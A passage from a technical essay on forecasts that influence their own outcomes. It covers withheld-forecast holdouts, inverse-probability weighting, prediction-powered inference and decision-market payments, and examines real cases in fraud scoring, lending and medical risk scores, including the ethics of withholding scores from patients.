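The square-root rule comes from models whose error falls as 1/n, and large neural networks may need many more labels. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that sample sizes calculated for regression don't apply directly to machine-learning models, which may need substantially more data to perform comparably. A better model may also need a larger holdout. In one simulation by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a random forest, which combines many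 decision trees, had a lower loss than logistic regression at every holdout size. Its best holdout was larger, presumably because it was still improving at sizes where the regression had levelled off.

Some models get worse for a while as their training data grow, which can give the total cost two low points. When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tested their methods on such a curve, the one that assumed steady improvement chose a size between the two low points, where the cost was far from the minimum, while the more flexible method found both low points.

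For language-model forecasters, the labels could take years to collect. Chandak and colleagues trained theirs on about 52,000 questions. *FutureWorld* uses about 500 questions a day. Withholding 10 percent of its forecasts would yield 50 labels a day, so collecting 52,000 would take almost three years. A developer could use fewer labels by starting from a model already trained on older questions, but those questions don't cover what has changed since.

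## Combining withheld cases with influenced ones

Suppose the newspaper makes 10,000 forecasts in a year and withholds 1,000 of them, leaving the operator with 1,000 unaffected outcomes and 9,000 influenced ones. Training only on the 1,000 is safe, but it discards information in the influenced outcomes, such as which banks are weak. Several methods make better use of a holdout, but some of them also let a predictor gain from its influence.

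In this example, 8,000 banks are sound and 2,000 are weak. Without a forecast, runs hit 2 percent of the sound banks and 30 percent of the weak ones, or 7.6 percent overall. Printed forecasts raise the rates to 3 percent for sound banks and 45 percent for weak ones.

### Weighting the withheld cases

Inverse-probability weighting is the correction applied earlier to the banks that the newspaper hadn't covered, except that the operator now sets each case's chance of staying unexposed. The estimated rate of runs without a forecast is

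(1/N) × Σ wᵢyᵢ/εᵢ

where N is the number of cases, wᵢ is 1 if the draw withheld forecast i and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is the outcome, and εᵢ is the withholding rate for that case. Replacing yᵢ with the squared error of the forecast gives a training loss. Each case has a probability εᵢ of counting 1/εᵢ times, so on average it counts once and the estimate is unbiased. The method assumes that every εᵢ is above zero and that the operator knows it.

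Large weights increase the variance. If all 10,000 banks had a 30 percent risk, the standard error of the estimated risk would be 1.7 percentage points with a withholding rate of 10 percent and 5.5 with a rate of 1 percent. Training also becomes less stable. Suppose a predictor learns from one case at a time, and a single run would raise its forecast from 0.3 to 0.3014 without weighting. With a withholding rate of 1 percent, the weight makes that step 100 times larger, so one run raises the forecast to 0.44. A single bank without a run would instead lower it from 0.3 to 0.24.

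If every case has the same withholding rate, the operator can leave out the weights, because multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which forecast is best. Weights matter when the rates differ. Suppose the editors agree to withhold 10 percent of forecasts about sound banks but only 1 percent of those about weak ones. We would expect 16 runs among the 800 withheld sound banks and 6 among the 20 withheld weak ones. With weights of 10 and 100, these count as 160 + 600 = 760 runs among 10,000 banks, which is the correct 7.6 percent. But each run at a withheld weak bank adds one percentage point to the estimate.

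*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) limits this noise by capping the weights, which introduces bias. A cap of 50 would lower the estimate to 4.6 percent. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013), a study of Bing's advertising system, instead drops cases with excessive weights and calculates how much the omission could change the estimate. Dropping the weak banks leaves an estimate of 1.6 percent. Weak banks are a fifth of the total and any share of them might suffer runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 21.6 percent, even before sampling error. When this range is wide, the operator should withhold more forecasts of the neglected kind, but more data of the kind already collected is enough when sampling error is the larger problem.

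### Correcting a rough model

The influenced outcomes can help if the operator first trains a rough model m on them and then uses the withheld cases to correct it:

(1/N) × Σ [m(xᵢ) + (wᵢ/εᵢ)(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))]

In the example, the rough model learns run rates of 3 percent for sound banks and 45 percent for weak ones, which average 11.4 percent over all the banks. Among the withheld cases, the actual rates are lower than the model predicts by 1 percentage point at sound banks and 15 at weak ones, or 3.8 points on average. Subtracting 3.8 from 11.4 gives a corrected average of 7.6 percent.

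Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting. If m is zero everywhere, it reduces to plain weighting. Zrnic and Candès (2024) note in *Active Statistical Inference* that with a single withholding rate it becomes prediction-powered inference, a recent method for combining a few real labels with many machine predictions. The general estimator is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it gives the right answer if either the withholding probabilities or the rough model is correct.

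A holdout has only half of this protection. A model trained on printed cases estimates g instead of f, so it is wrong by design, and the estimate depends on the probabilities being right. If the operator believes the withholding rate for weak banks was 10 percent when it was really 5, plain weighting would give 4.6 percent and the corrected model 9.1 percent, which halves the error but can't remove it.

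The gain in precision is small here. With 1,000 withheld forecasts, the standard error is 0.84 points using the clean labels alone and 0.79 with the rough model, the same improvement as adding a little over 100 withheld forecasts. Even a perfect model of f would reduce the standard error only to 0.77, because most of the variation in outcomes is chance. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80 percent fewer labels in some experiments, but bank runs are much harder to predict from the available data.

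A rough model can also make the estimate worse. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic method beats the clean labels alone only if Var(m) < 2Cov(y, m). In the example, the model's gap between weak and sound banks must be less than twice the true gap of 28 points, and at 42 points it is. If printed forecasts had raised the rate at weak banks to 70 percent, the operator would have gotten a better estimate from the clean labels alone.

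A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's predictions by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance. Here the best multiplier is about two thirds, which shrinks the gap from 42 points back to 28. In large samples, PPI++ does at least as well as the clean labels alone, but this isn't guaranteed for small holdouts. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that, with n clean labels, PPI++ improves on those labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.10 for 100 labels but 0.71 for the four labels a year that a forecaster of sovereign defaults might collect.

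The method also requires the operator to train the rough model on different cases from those used to correct it. Otherwise the model's errors look too small and the confidence intervals are too narrow. If data are scarce, the operator can split them into parts, train on some and correct on the rest, then rotate the parts.

*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) shows that PPI++ can match the doubly robust estimate of the average outcome in one arm of an experiment. The withheld cases are such an arm. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimator in a related setting, to evaluate predictors when outcomes are known only for selected cases.

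### Withholding more where the model errs

The operator can also choose which kinds of forecast to withhold more often. Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the corrected estimate as

(1/N) × (Var(y) + E[(y − m(x))² × (1/ε(x) − 1)])

so withholding matters most where the rough model makes large errors. For estimating an average, the best rate for each type of case is proportional to the model's root mean squared error on that type, as *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) explains.

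Even a perfect model has a root mean squared error of 0.14 on sound banks and 0.46 on weak ones. With 1,000 forecasts to withhold, the best rates are therefore 6.9 percent for sound banks and 22.5 percent for weak ones. These rates lower the standard error from 0.77 to 0.65 points, and a uniform rate would need about 1,390 withheld forecasts to do the same. But they also withhold more of the warnings that depositors most want. They are the best rates for estimating an average, and training an accurate predictor may require different ones.

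Uneven rates can do worse than uniform ones if the operator misjudges the model's errors. Swapping the two error figures, for example, would raise the standard error to 1.15 points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025) address this by choosing rates between the uniform and uneven ones, depending on how reliable the error estimates are. They design the mixture never to do worse than uniform sampling.

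Uneven withholding rates create a further problem if they depend on the forecast itself, as when the editors refused to withhold any forecast above 0.9. Even if they withheld 1 percent of such forecasts and 10 percent of the rest, a forecast of 0.95 would have a lower expected penalty than the honest 0.3, at 0.006 against 0.021. Dividing each penalty by its withholding rate corrects this, giving 0.63 against 0.21, but no weight can correct for a rate of zero.

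### Paying forecasters whose advice decides the outcome

Decision markets apply the same correction to payments. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each possible action, and a decision maker then chooses one, so only the chosen action has a result to score.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays for improvements on its current forecast. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert is paid nothing because the market's forecast for wind hasn't improved. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the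 expert can expect to earn 2/9.

The solution is to choose at random, with a nonzero probability for every action, and to divide the payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 90 percent of the time. An honest expert now expects a payment of 0.1 × (1/0.1) × 2/9, or about 0.22. Lying about wind makes solar the likely choice, but the expected payment for solar is still 0.22 because 0.9 × (1/0.9) is also 1. The false forecast for wind has an expected cost of 0.32, so an expert who lies expects to lose about 0.10 overall.

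Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that no payment rule makes honesty the uniquely best policy in such a market unless every action has a positive probability of being taken. As the probability of an unpopular action approaches zero, the market's possible losses grow without limit. The company must also sometimes take the action that looks worse, an inefficiency that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid.

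### Treating the forecast as an input

A model can learn the forecast's influence instead of correcting for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model that predicts the outcome from the features x and the published forecast p. They call this "predicting from predictions". If it works, the model learns g(x, p) for any forecast p the newspaper might print.

Adding the forecast as an input fails when the original predictor is deterministic. Suppose a balance-sheet score x runs from 0 to 0.6, the true risk of a run is x + 0.5p, and the newspaper always prints the forecast p = x. Runs then occur at a rate of 1.5x. The formulas x + 0.5p, 1.5x and 1.5p fit the data equally well, but for a bank with a score of 0.3 they put the risk at 0.3, 0.45 and 0 when p is zero. In simulations based on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding the forecast as an input in this situation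 made things worse, because the model relied entirely on the forecast and then did badly when a different predictor took over.

Randomizing the forecasts solves the problem. For banks with a score of 0.3, the newspaper could toss a coin and print either 0.2 or 0.4. Runs would follow 40 percent of the lower forecasts and 50 percent of the higher ones. The slope is therefore 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and extending the line back to p = 0 gives a run rate of 0.3. With 1,000 banks in each group, the standard error of this estimate is 3.5 percentage points, about the same as withholding 174 forecasts would give. Every bank gets a forecast, but 2,000 of the forecasts are deliberately off by 0.1.

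The calculation also assumes that the effect is linear and that printing a forecast of zero has the same effect as printing nothing. The second assumption holds in the running example, but real depositors might find a printed zero reassuring. Without such assumptions, we can estimate from the data only the effects of forecasts like those the newspaper printed, whereas a holdout measures the no-forecast case directly.

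Forecasts that come in categories also provide a way to estimate the effect. If the newspaper prints "high risk" for every score of at least 0.25, banks just above and just below that line are nearly identical. If 25 percent of the banks just below the line had runs and 37 percent of those just above it did, the warning would add 12 percentage points, assuming nothing else changes abruptly at the line. Applying that figure to banks far from the line also requires assuming that the warning's effect doesn't depend on the score.

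Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that the forecast's effect can be identified when the predictor is a more complicated function of x than the direct effect of x on the outcome. If the newspaper prints x² and the direct effect is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts. But the analyst has to assume that the direct effect is a straight line, since the data can't confirm it. All these results assume that a forecast about one bank doesn't affect another.

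### When the loss still rewards influence

Training can reward influence even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose the newspaper prints a network's raw output and uses withheld cases only to calculate a corrected estimate of f. One version outputs 0.6 in the running example, and another outputs 1.0. Runs follow 30 percent of the withheld forecasts, so the corrections are −0.3 and −0.7, and both corrected estimates equal 0.3. But a developer who compares the versions' errors on printed cases will keep the one that outputs 1.0, as with the two checkpoints earlier, and this choice won't show in the corrected estimate.

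A loss can safely include influenced outcomes if the answer being scored could not have changed them. A separate rough model meets this condition when nobody outside the training process sees its predictions. It learns from the effects of an older forecast, which it did not help cause. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in Requirement 3.36, which still lets a predictor learn to forecast its own effects.

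| Method | Do influenced outcomes enter the loss? | Can influence be rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting withheld cases | No | No, if the draw and the seal hold |
| Weighting printed cases to compare predictors | Yes | Yes |
| Rough model with a correction | Yes, when training the rough model | Only if people also see the rough model's forecasts |
| Prediction-powered inference during repeated retraining | Yes | Yes, if developers compare deployed predictors on these outcomes |
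| Forecast as an input | Yes | Not when fitting old records, but possibly when choosing the next forecast |
| Scaled payments in decision markets | Yes | Not for steering the decision, but yes for changing the outcome directly |

Weighting printed cases uses nearly the same formula as weighting withheld ones but has the opposite effect. Swaminathan and Joachims estimate how a new system would perform if deployed by weighting each recorded result by the new system's probability of making the same choice, divided by the old system's. If the newspaper printed forecasts of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 at random and applied this method, it would get unbiased estimates of each forecast's squared error after publication and would choose 1.0. The method suits advertising because an advertising system is supposed to cause clicks.

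*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to predictors that developers retrain repeatedly on outcomes the predictors have influenced. The method estimates the performatively stable predictor, so in the running example it would give a more precise estimate of 0.6, not 0.3. The paper also shows that errors carry over from each round to the next. In the example, half of each error carries over, so with 1,000 labels per round the standard error settles at 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.5. A 95 percent confidence interval that ignored this would contain the stable value only about 91 percent of the time.

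When the forecast is an input, a model that has correctly learned 0.3 + 0.5p can give any of the running example's three answers, depending on how the developer uses it after training. If the developer uses it to find the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, the result is 1.0, even though no new outcome has entered the training data.

Decision-market payments work only if experts affect the future solely through the decision. Suppose the newspaper treats printing and withholding as its two actions and asks for a forecast for each. Scaled payments would remove any reason to influence the draw, and the best-paid forecast for the withheld case would be 0.3. But depositors would still react to a printed forecast, so the best-paid forecast for the printed case would be 1.0. To remove the reward for influencing depositors, the newspaper would have to pay only for the withheld forecast,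 as in the counterfactual oracle design.

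## Holdouts in use and what they cost the people in them

Most of these corrections need cases where someone received no forecast. Companies that score payments and loan applications collect similar cases by making the prediction but withholding the action it would trigger. For example, a lender might calculate every applicant's risk of default, then approve a random few of those it would normally refuse.

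A prediction can still influence the outcome when the action is withheld. If the lender withholds a refusal but uses the risk estimate to set the interest rate, a high estimate can still make the borrower more likely to default. To remove every effect, the lender would have to keep the estimate from everyone who deals with the loan. If the lender uses the estimate only to decide whether to refuse the loan, withholding the refusal is enough.

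Refusing a loan also leaves the lender without a label, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A hospital that uses a medical score does learn whether each patient fell ill, though the score may have affected the outcome.

### Letting suspicious payments through

Stripe, which processes online card payments, scores each charge for its risk of fraud. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a model that blocks every charge with a score above 50. A year after its release, engineers train a replacement with the same method and features on newer data, and it performs much worse. Manapat mainly blames the blocking, though fraudsters also change their tactics. The old model had stopped the most suspicious charges, so nobody found out which of them were fraudulent.

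Manapat's remedy is to let through a random 5 percent of the charges that the model would block. The talk illustrates this with a million invented charges:

| Fraud score | Charges | Charges completed | Fraud among those completed | Estimated fraud if all were completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

If a model were trained only on the low-scoring charges, the fraud rate in its training data would be 1.1 percent, when the true rate is about 9 percent. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this, as before, by counting each of the 5,000 released charges 20 times. The engineers can also calculate that the current model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent, and test any number of new models on the same data.

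In this example, Stripe lets through 4,000 fraudulent payments that it could have stopped. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the business that made the sale loses the money. But 1,000 honest customers complete purchases that the model would have blocked. Manapat suggests treating the losses as a budget, perhaps $10,000 a month, and spending most of it on charges with scores just above 50, where the model is least certain. Stripe might release only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of the charges that score 100. These figures are all illustrations, and Manapat doesn't give Stripe's real rate or losses.

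When Stripe tried to track the model's accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the estimates jumped whenever a charge with a low release rate entered or left the period, because a charge released at a rate of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times. A fraudster may also try the same card ten times in a row. Those attempts aren't independent, so Manapat recommends using a single random draw to decide whether to release or block the whole checkout session.

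Releasing a charge doesn't necessarily remove the score's influence. Stripe's system also lets businesses review payments by hand if the model rates them moderately risky. If a reviewer sees the score and cancels the order, the score has still determined the outcome.

Manapat adapted the method from Microsoft and Facebook research on advertising, where the same problem arises because people can click only on the ads a model selects for them.

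### Lending to people the model would refuse

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,967 of these loans, which make up 3.3 percent of the applications in its dataset. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39 percent of those approved in the usual way.

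Kozodoi and colleagues used the random approvals to test models, not to train them. Lenders have long tried to avoid making such loans by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, and the researchers used the random sample to check how well this worked. Of nine methods for correcting the training data, only four did better on average than ignoring rejected applicants. The worst method assumed that every rejected applicant would have defaulted. The researchers' own method, which adds guessed labels only for carefully selected applicants, did best, but it recovered only about a quarter of the loss due to missing labels in a simulation where they knew the true outcomes.

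At these rates, 1,967 random approvals would produce about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary ones, though the paper doesn't report how much money Monedo lost on the random approvals. Bad loans can also hurt the borrowers, since a person who falls months behind on a loan may be worse off than one who never got it.

A lender can spend less by experimenting only with applicants it nearly accepted. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment that a South African lender ran in 2004. Loan officers divided rejected applicants into 705 clearly bad risks and 787 borderline cases. A computer then randomly selected borderline applicants for the officers to approve, each with a 25 or 50 percent chance depending on credit score. The lender made 172 loans this way and earned an estimated $32 on each. Borrowers repaid 71.5 percent of these loans in full,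 compared with 76.4 percent of ordinary first loans.

The experiment also appears to have helped the applicants, even though the loans cost 200 percent a year. Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it left rejected, and they were less likely to report household hunger. But they did somewhat worse on a combined measure of stress and depression. None of the applicants knew that chance played a part in the decision.

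Karlan and Zinman wanted to measure the effects of credit, so their data would be less suitable for retraining a model. The computer selected 325 applicants for approval, but loan officers, whose pay depended partly on repayment, lent to only 53 percent of them. If the officers chose the safest applicants, the repayment rate of 71.5 percent is too optimistic for borderline applicants in general. Comparing everyone the computer selected with everyone it didn't still gives a fair estimate of how the offer affected people's lives, but it can't show whether the 153 selected applicants who got no loan would have repaid. The data also contain no labels for the 705 clearly bad risks, who had no chance of approval.

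*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* recommends that lenders use a similar design, in which a statistical model identifies the borderline applicants, to take controlled risks while they refine their criteria.

### Withholding the score itself

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Wales that withheld a prediction instead of an action. The prediction was PRISM, a score that estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. The trial grouped 32 general practices into 11 clusters that received the PRISM software in random order, and doctors worked without the score until their cluster's turn came. The researchers could compare care with and without the score for about 230,000 patients while allowing for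 seasons and longer trends.

The score was meant to help doctors keep patients out of hospital, but after its introduction emergency admissions rose by 1 percent, outpatient visits by 5 percent, and the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) by £76 per patient. Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that it benefited patients or the NHS, so the patients who waited longest for it don't seem to have lost anything by waiting.

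The trial shows that withholding a score doesn't always leave patients worse off, but it doesn't show that an accurate score is useless. Staff logged in only 260 times in total, about eight times per practice, and mostly printed lists of patients to meet the conditions of a separate payment scheme. That scheme required practices to start reviewing high-risk patients once they had the software, so the trial measured the effect of the score and the reviews together.

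The trial was meant to evaluate PRISM, not to update it, but the outcomes from before each practice got the software could have served both purposes, since PRISM hadn't influenced them. Introducing a new score in random order is also one of the gentlest ways to collect such outcomes, because the patients who wait don't lose anything they already had. However, this works only once. Collecting such outcomes for later updates would mean taking the score away from some patients.

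None of the forecasters of world events described earlier, such as *FutureWorld* and *AlphaBet*, reports withholding a random share of its forecasts from readers. The debate over whether withholding is acceptable has mostly been about patients.

### The ethics of going without a score

A social media company can easily withhold predictions about which ads people will click, because nobody's health depends on them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, contrast this with medicine and judge medical holdouts by four standard principles of medical ethics.

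Beneficence, the duty to do good, gives reasons both for and against a holdout. A doctor who has an accurate score should use it for their patient. But if every doctor does so for every patient, the next version of the score will be trained on influenced labels and will work less well for all patients. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, creates a similar conflict. Patients in a holdout may miss a treatment they need, but without one, the score may become inaccurate and lead doctors to overlook patients at high risk. Chislett and colleagues add that a patient's consent doesn't make it acceptable to expose them to serious harm.

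Autonomy is the patient's right to decide. Patients in a holdout can still have any treatment, but they choose without information that the hospital could have given them. If nobody tells them about the holdout, they may reasonably assume that their doctor is using every available tool. Justice requires the holdout to represent the whole population, so that the next score works for everyone and no group bears more than its share of the risk.

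Doctors may assign treatments at random in a clinical trial when the medical community is genuinely uncertain which is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues argue that holdouts, though they resemble trials, rarely meet this condition. If a score has been shown to improve care, doctors know that patients in the holdout are getting the worse option, and if it hasn't improved care, the hospital has no reason to keep using it. Holdouts also serve a different purpose from trials, since they are meant to keep an existing tool from getting worse rather than to discover something that might improve care.

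The Welsh results suggest that equipoise may be more common than this argument implies. Doctors could reasonably have expected PRISM to help, and it apparently didn't. When a hospital has adopted a score only because it is accurate, nobody yet knows whether it helps patients. A randomized holdout would then be a fair trial that could also supply training labels.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that when a score does help, refusing to use a holdout can be the less ethical choice. A holdout confines the harm from missing or inaccurate predictions to the people in it, whereas the alternatives spread inaccuracy across the whole population. The harm to each person can also be small, as in the pre-eclampsia example. They worry that the damage from naive updating could go unnoticed in the United States. By their account, developers there can update a score without new approval, whereas in the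 European Union each update needs approval as if it were a new score.

This reply adds up harms and benefits across different people, so it is most convincing when those who go without a score are likely to benefit later. SPARRA, Scotland's score for emergency admissions, is a good candidate. The health service recalculates it every month for almost everyone in the country, so a person who goes without it for a year could have many years of better scores afterwards. Chislett and colleagues also think withholding it would do little immediate harm, because it predicts admissions over a year and family doctors treat it as a small part of what they know about a patient.

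Chislett and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to detect a life-threatening reaction to infection. They rule out a holdout, with or without consent, even though an inaccurate sepsis score is more dangerous than an inaccurate admissions score. The model updates its estimate every 15 minutes and alerts staff, who may need to act before the next update. A patient whose alert is withheld could die, and may never need the improved model. Patients this ill also cannot give meaningful consent. In general, Chislett and colleagues expect the need for clean labels to be greatest where going without a score is most dangerous.

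### Choosing who goes without

Asking for volunteers would respect patients' autonomy, but it could bias the data, much as the unrecorded rumor did in the example of the weak banks. If patients with unrecorded healthy habits volunteer more often, the holdout will understate how common the illness is, and balancing the volunteers by age or sex won't correct this. Volunteering can also be unfair if some groups feel more pressure to agree.

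Choosing individual patients at random avoids the bias only if they can't refuse. Chislett and colleagues consider this defensible if the predicted outcome wouldn't cause immediate serious harm and the patients aren't in a vulnerable state. They point out that in the United Kingdom, developers don't necessarily need consent to train a model on health records, and doctors don't need it to use one. But withholding a helpful tool from patients for other people's benefit goes further, and they warn that doing so without consent could damage trust in the health system.

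A compromise is to choose whole hospitals or districts at random. Each doctor can then treat all patients alike, and is less likely to apply what they learn from the scores to patients without one. But care then depends on where a patient lives. The data are also less informative, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. If the outcomes of any two patients at the same hospital have a correlation of just 0.01, the average outcome for 10,000 patients from ten equally large hospitals is only about as precise as the average for 910 patients drawn individually. With so few hospitals, the draw could also easily produce an unrepresentative group.

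The Welsh trial used clusters and didn't ask patients for individual consent. Posters in each practice told patients that they could withdraw their data from the analysis, but patients had no say in when their doctors received the score.

### Scotland's fallback

Scotland had to update SPARRA without a holdout. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built the new version from 2013 to 2018 records of about 4.8 million residents. Family doctors had access to the previous version throughout that period, so any admissions they prevented by using it would make those patients look lower-risk than they were.

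The same problem affects comparisons between the versions. Among the 50,000 people each version scored highest, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission in the new version's group than in the old version's. The new version is probably more accurate, but doctors may also have prevented some admissions in the old version's group, because they could see those patients' scores.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a fallback that calculated both the old score and the refitted one and used the larger. If good care has made a patient look safe, the old score keeps the warning in place. When the result is too high, the patient probably gets some unnecessary attention from a doctor, which is usually better than a missed warning.

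Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the new version, say this approach doesn't generalize. A few invented cases show how it can fail. Suppose the old score for a certain kind of patient is 40 percent, and the extra care it prompts halves the risk. The last row uses the bank from the running example, where publishing a forecast of 30 percent raises the chance of a run.

| Case | True risk with no score | Old score | Refitted score | Larger of the two |
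|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whose underlying risk hasn't changed | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Patient whose underlying risk has fallen | 20% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Patient whose underlying risk has risen | 60% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Bank with a published forecast | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |

The fallback gives the right answer only in the first case. It can't follow a falling risk, because updates can never lower the score for a given kind of patient. It can also miss a rising risk if good care hides the increase. For the bank, where the forecast makes the event more likely, the fallback selects the influenced estimate.

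Even if the underlying risk hasn't changed, the method depends on the old score having been right. Scotland has used some version of SPARRA since 2006, and the version being replaced dates from 2012 or 2013, so its training data may already reflect how doctors responded to earlier versions. If so, even the larger score would be too low.

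## Recording exposure and the history of each label

Scottish family doctors had access to the old SPARRA scores, but access doesn't show which patients' scores a doctor read. Provenance rules and holdouts both need a record of where each forecast went and how each outcome was established.

### One forecast, from commitment to decision

Here is an invented record for one of the newspaper's forecasts:

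| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Bank A limit withdrawals on any day in June? |
| Information used | Saved copies of the balance sheet and news articles |
| Forecast | 0.30 |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Time of commitment | May 29, 10:00 |
| Withholding probability | 10 percent |
| Draw | 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1; below 0.10, so withhold |
| Time of release | July 2, 15:00, for scoring |
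| Known recipients before release | None; access log complete |
| Copies and other models given the question | Version 4.1, on May 20; delivery log missing |
| Outcome and source | No limits, according to the regulator's daily notices |
| Time of resolution | End of June 30; a clerk recorded it on July 2 at 09:00 |
| Had the clerk seen a forecast? | No |

Most of this record supports admitting the label. The operator stored the forecast before making the draw, the draw called for withholding it, and nobody opened it until the clerk had recorded the outcome. But somebody had also asked version 4.1 of the predictor the same question, and no log shows whether anyone, such as a large depositor, received that answer.

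The operator rejects the label because unknown exposure counts as exposure. If the missing log turns up and shows that version 4.1's answer reached no one, the operator can admit the label. Outcomes that no forecast could have affected, such as eclipses, don't need this check.

Treating labels as clean unless there is evidence of exposure would reward bad record-keeping. An operator who kept no logs would have no such evidence, and so would train on every label, including any that the predictor had influenced.

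The cautious default of excluding uncertain cases reduces the amount of data and can bias the rest. Suppose the newspaper withholds 1,000 forecasts and 300 of the banks suffer runs. A run makes the staff curious, and some of them open the sealed forecast before the clerk has recorded the outcome. As a result, the operator is unsure what the clerk knew in 30 percent of the cases with a run, but in only 5 percent of the others. The operator then admits 210 cases with a run and 665 without one, so the rate of runs in the admitted data is 24 percent instead of 30. To prevent this, the operator can lock every forecast until the same fixed date after its question closes. If a log fails, it is safer to discard every case from the affected period than only those in doubt.

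A list of recipients can prove exposure, but it can't rule it out once a forecast has been sent outside the organization, because a subscriber can forward an email. In practice, if a forecast could have affected an outcome, the default rarely admits that outcome unless the operator sealed the forecast.

The row for copies and other models is the hardest to complete, and for a downloadable predictor it can never be completed. A strict reading of the default would therefore reject nearly every later label. A workable compromise is to count only the operator's own predictor, including its copies and earlier versions. Other organizations' forecasts then belong to the conditions under which f is defined, like the aspirin that doctors prescribe without a score. The compromise is hard to defend if another organization's model gives nearly the same answers as the sealed forecasts.

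### Why the record can't wait

Websites that choose content at random have already encountered most of the problems that can affect exposure records. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN homepage. The service uses the same kind of weighting as Swaminathan and Joachims, which its designers call multiworld testing. For each choice, it records the information it had about the reader, the story it chose and the probability of choosing that story. If the reader clicks, the service adds the click to the record later. The recorded probability is used in the same way as the withholding probability in a holdout.

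Agarwal and colleagues introduced errors into a day of MSN data, trained a system on the result, and compared its estimated performance on the training data and on later test data. With correct data, the two estimates agreed to within 5 percent. The table shows the factor by which they differed after each error, and a similar mistake the newspaper could make.

| Change to the MSN training data | Factor | Similar mistake at the newspaper |
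|---|---|---|
| Overrode 10 percent of the choices but kept the old probabilities | 3.0 | Editors print a forecast that the draw withheld |
| Added an input that identified the chosen story | 8.7 | The result of the draw gets into the predictor's inputs |
| Reset the browsing history in 20 percent of records | 1.2 | The record links to a balance sheet that the bank later revises |
| Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 | A source document disappears |
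| Moved clicks on the two most popular stories earlier | 1.3 | Runs enter the data before the banks that survive |

The first error is common because people overrule automated choices for good reasons. MSN's editors sometimes pin breaking news in place, and a typical system then records only the editors' choice. In the earlier example of weak banks, a draw withheld 20 forecasts, about half of them for banks that were the subject of a rumor. If the editors print eight of the forecasts about rumored banks anyway, about two of the remaining 12 banks will have runs, a rate of 17 percent instead of 30. An analyst with a log of only what the newspaper finally did could mistake those 12 for a random sample. Logging the original draw as well would at least let the analyst see that eight of the 20 are missing.

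To avoid the last error in the table, the Decision Service waits the same length of time before releasing each record for training. At MSN it waited ten minutes, and a story without a click by then counted as not clicked. The newspaper would have to wait until each question's scheduled closing date, even if a run had already settled the answer.

The operator also can't rely on recalculating an old forecast. Someone may have replaced the model, and a language model that searches the news would find different articles today. If the forecast is lost, the operator can't learn its effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a model trained only on features and outcomes, without the forecasts people saw. They prove that when forecasts affect outcomes linearly, changing the predictor adds error to this model that grows with the square of the difference between the old and new forecasts. In the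 running example, a model trained while the newspaper printed 0.3 learns a run rate of 0.45. If the newspaper then prints 0.6 for the same banks, the rate rises to 0.6 and the model is 15 percentage points too low. Recording the withholding probabilities wouldn't prevent this, because they don't include the forecasts.

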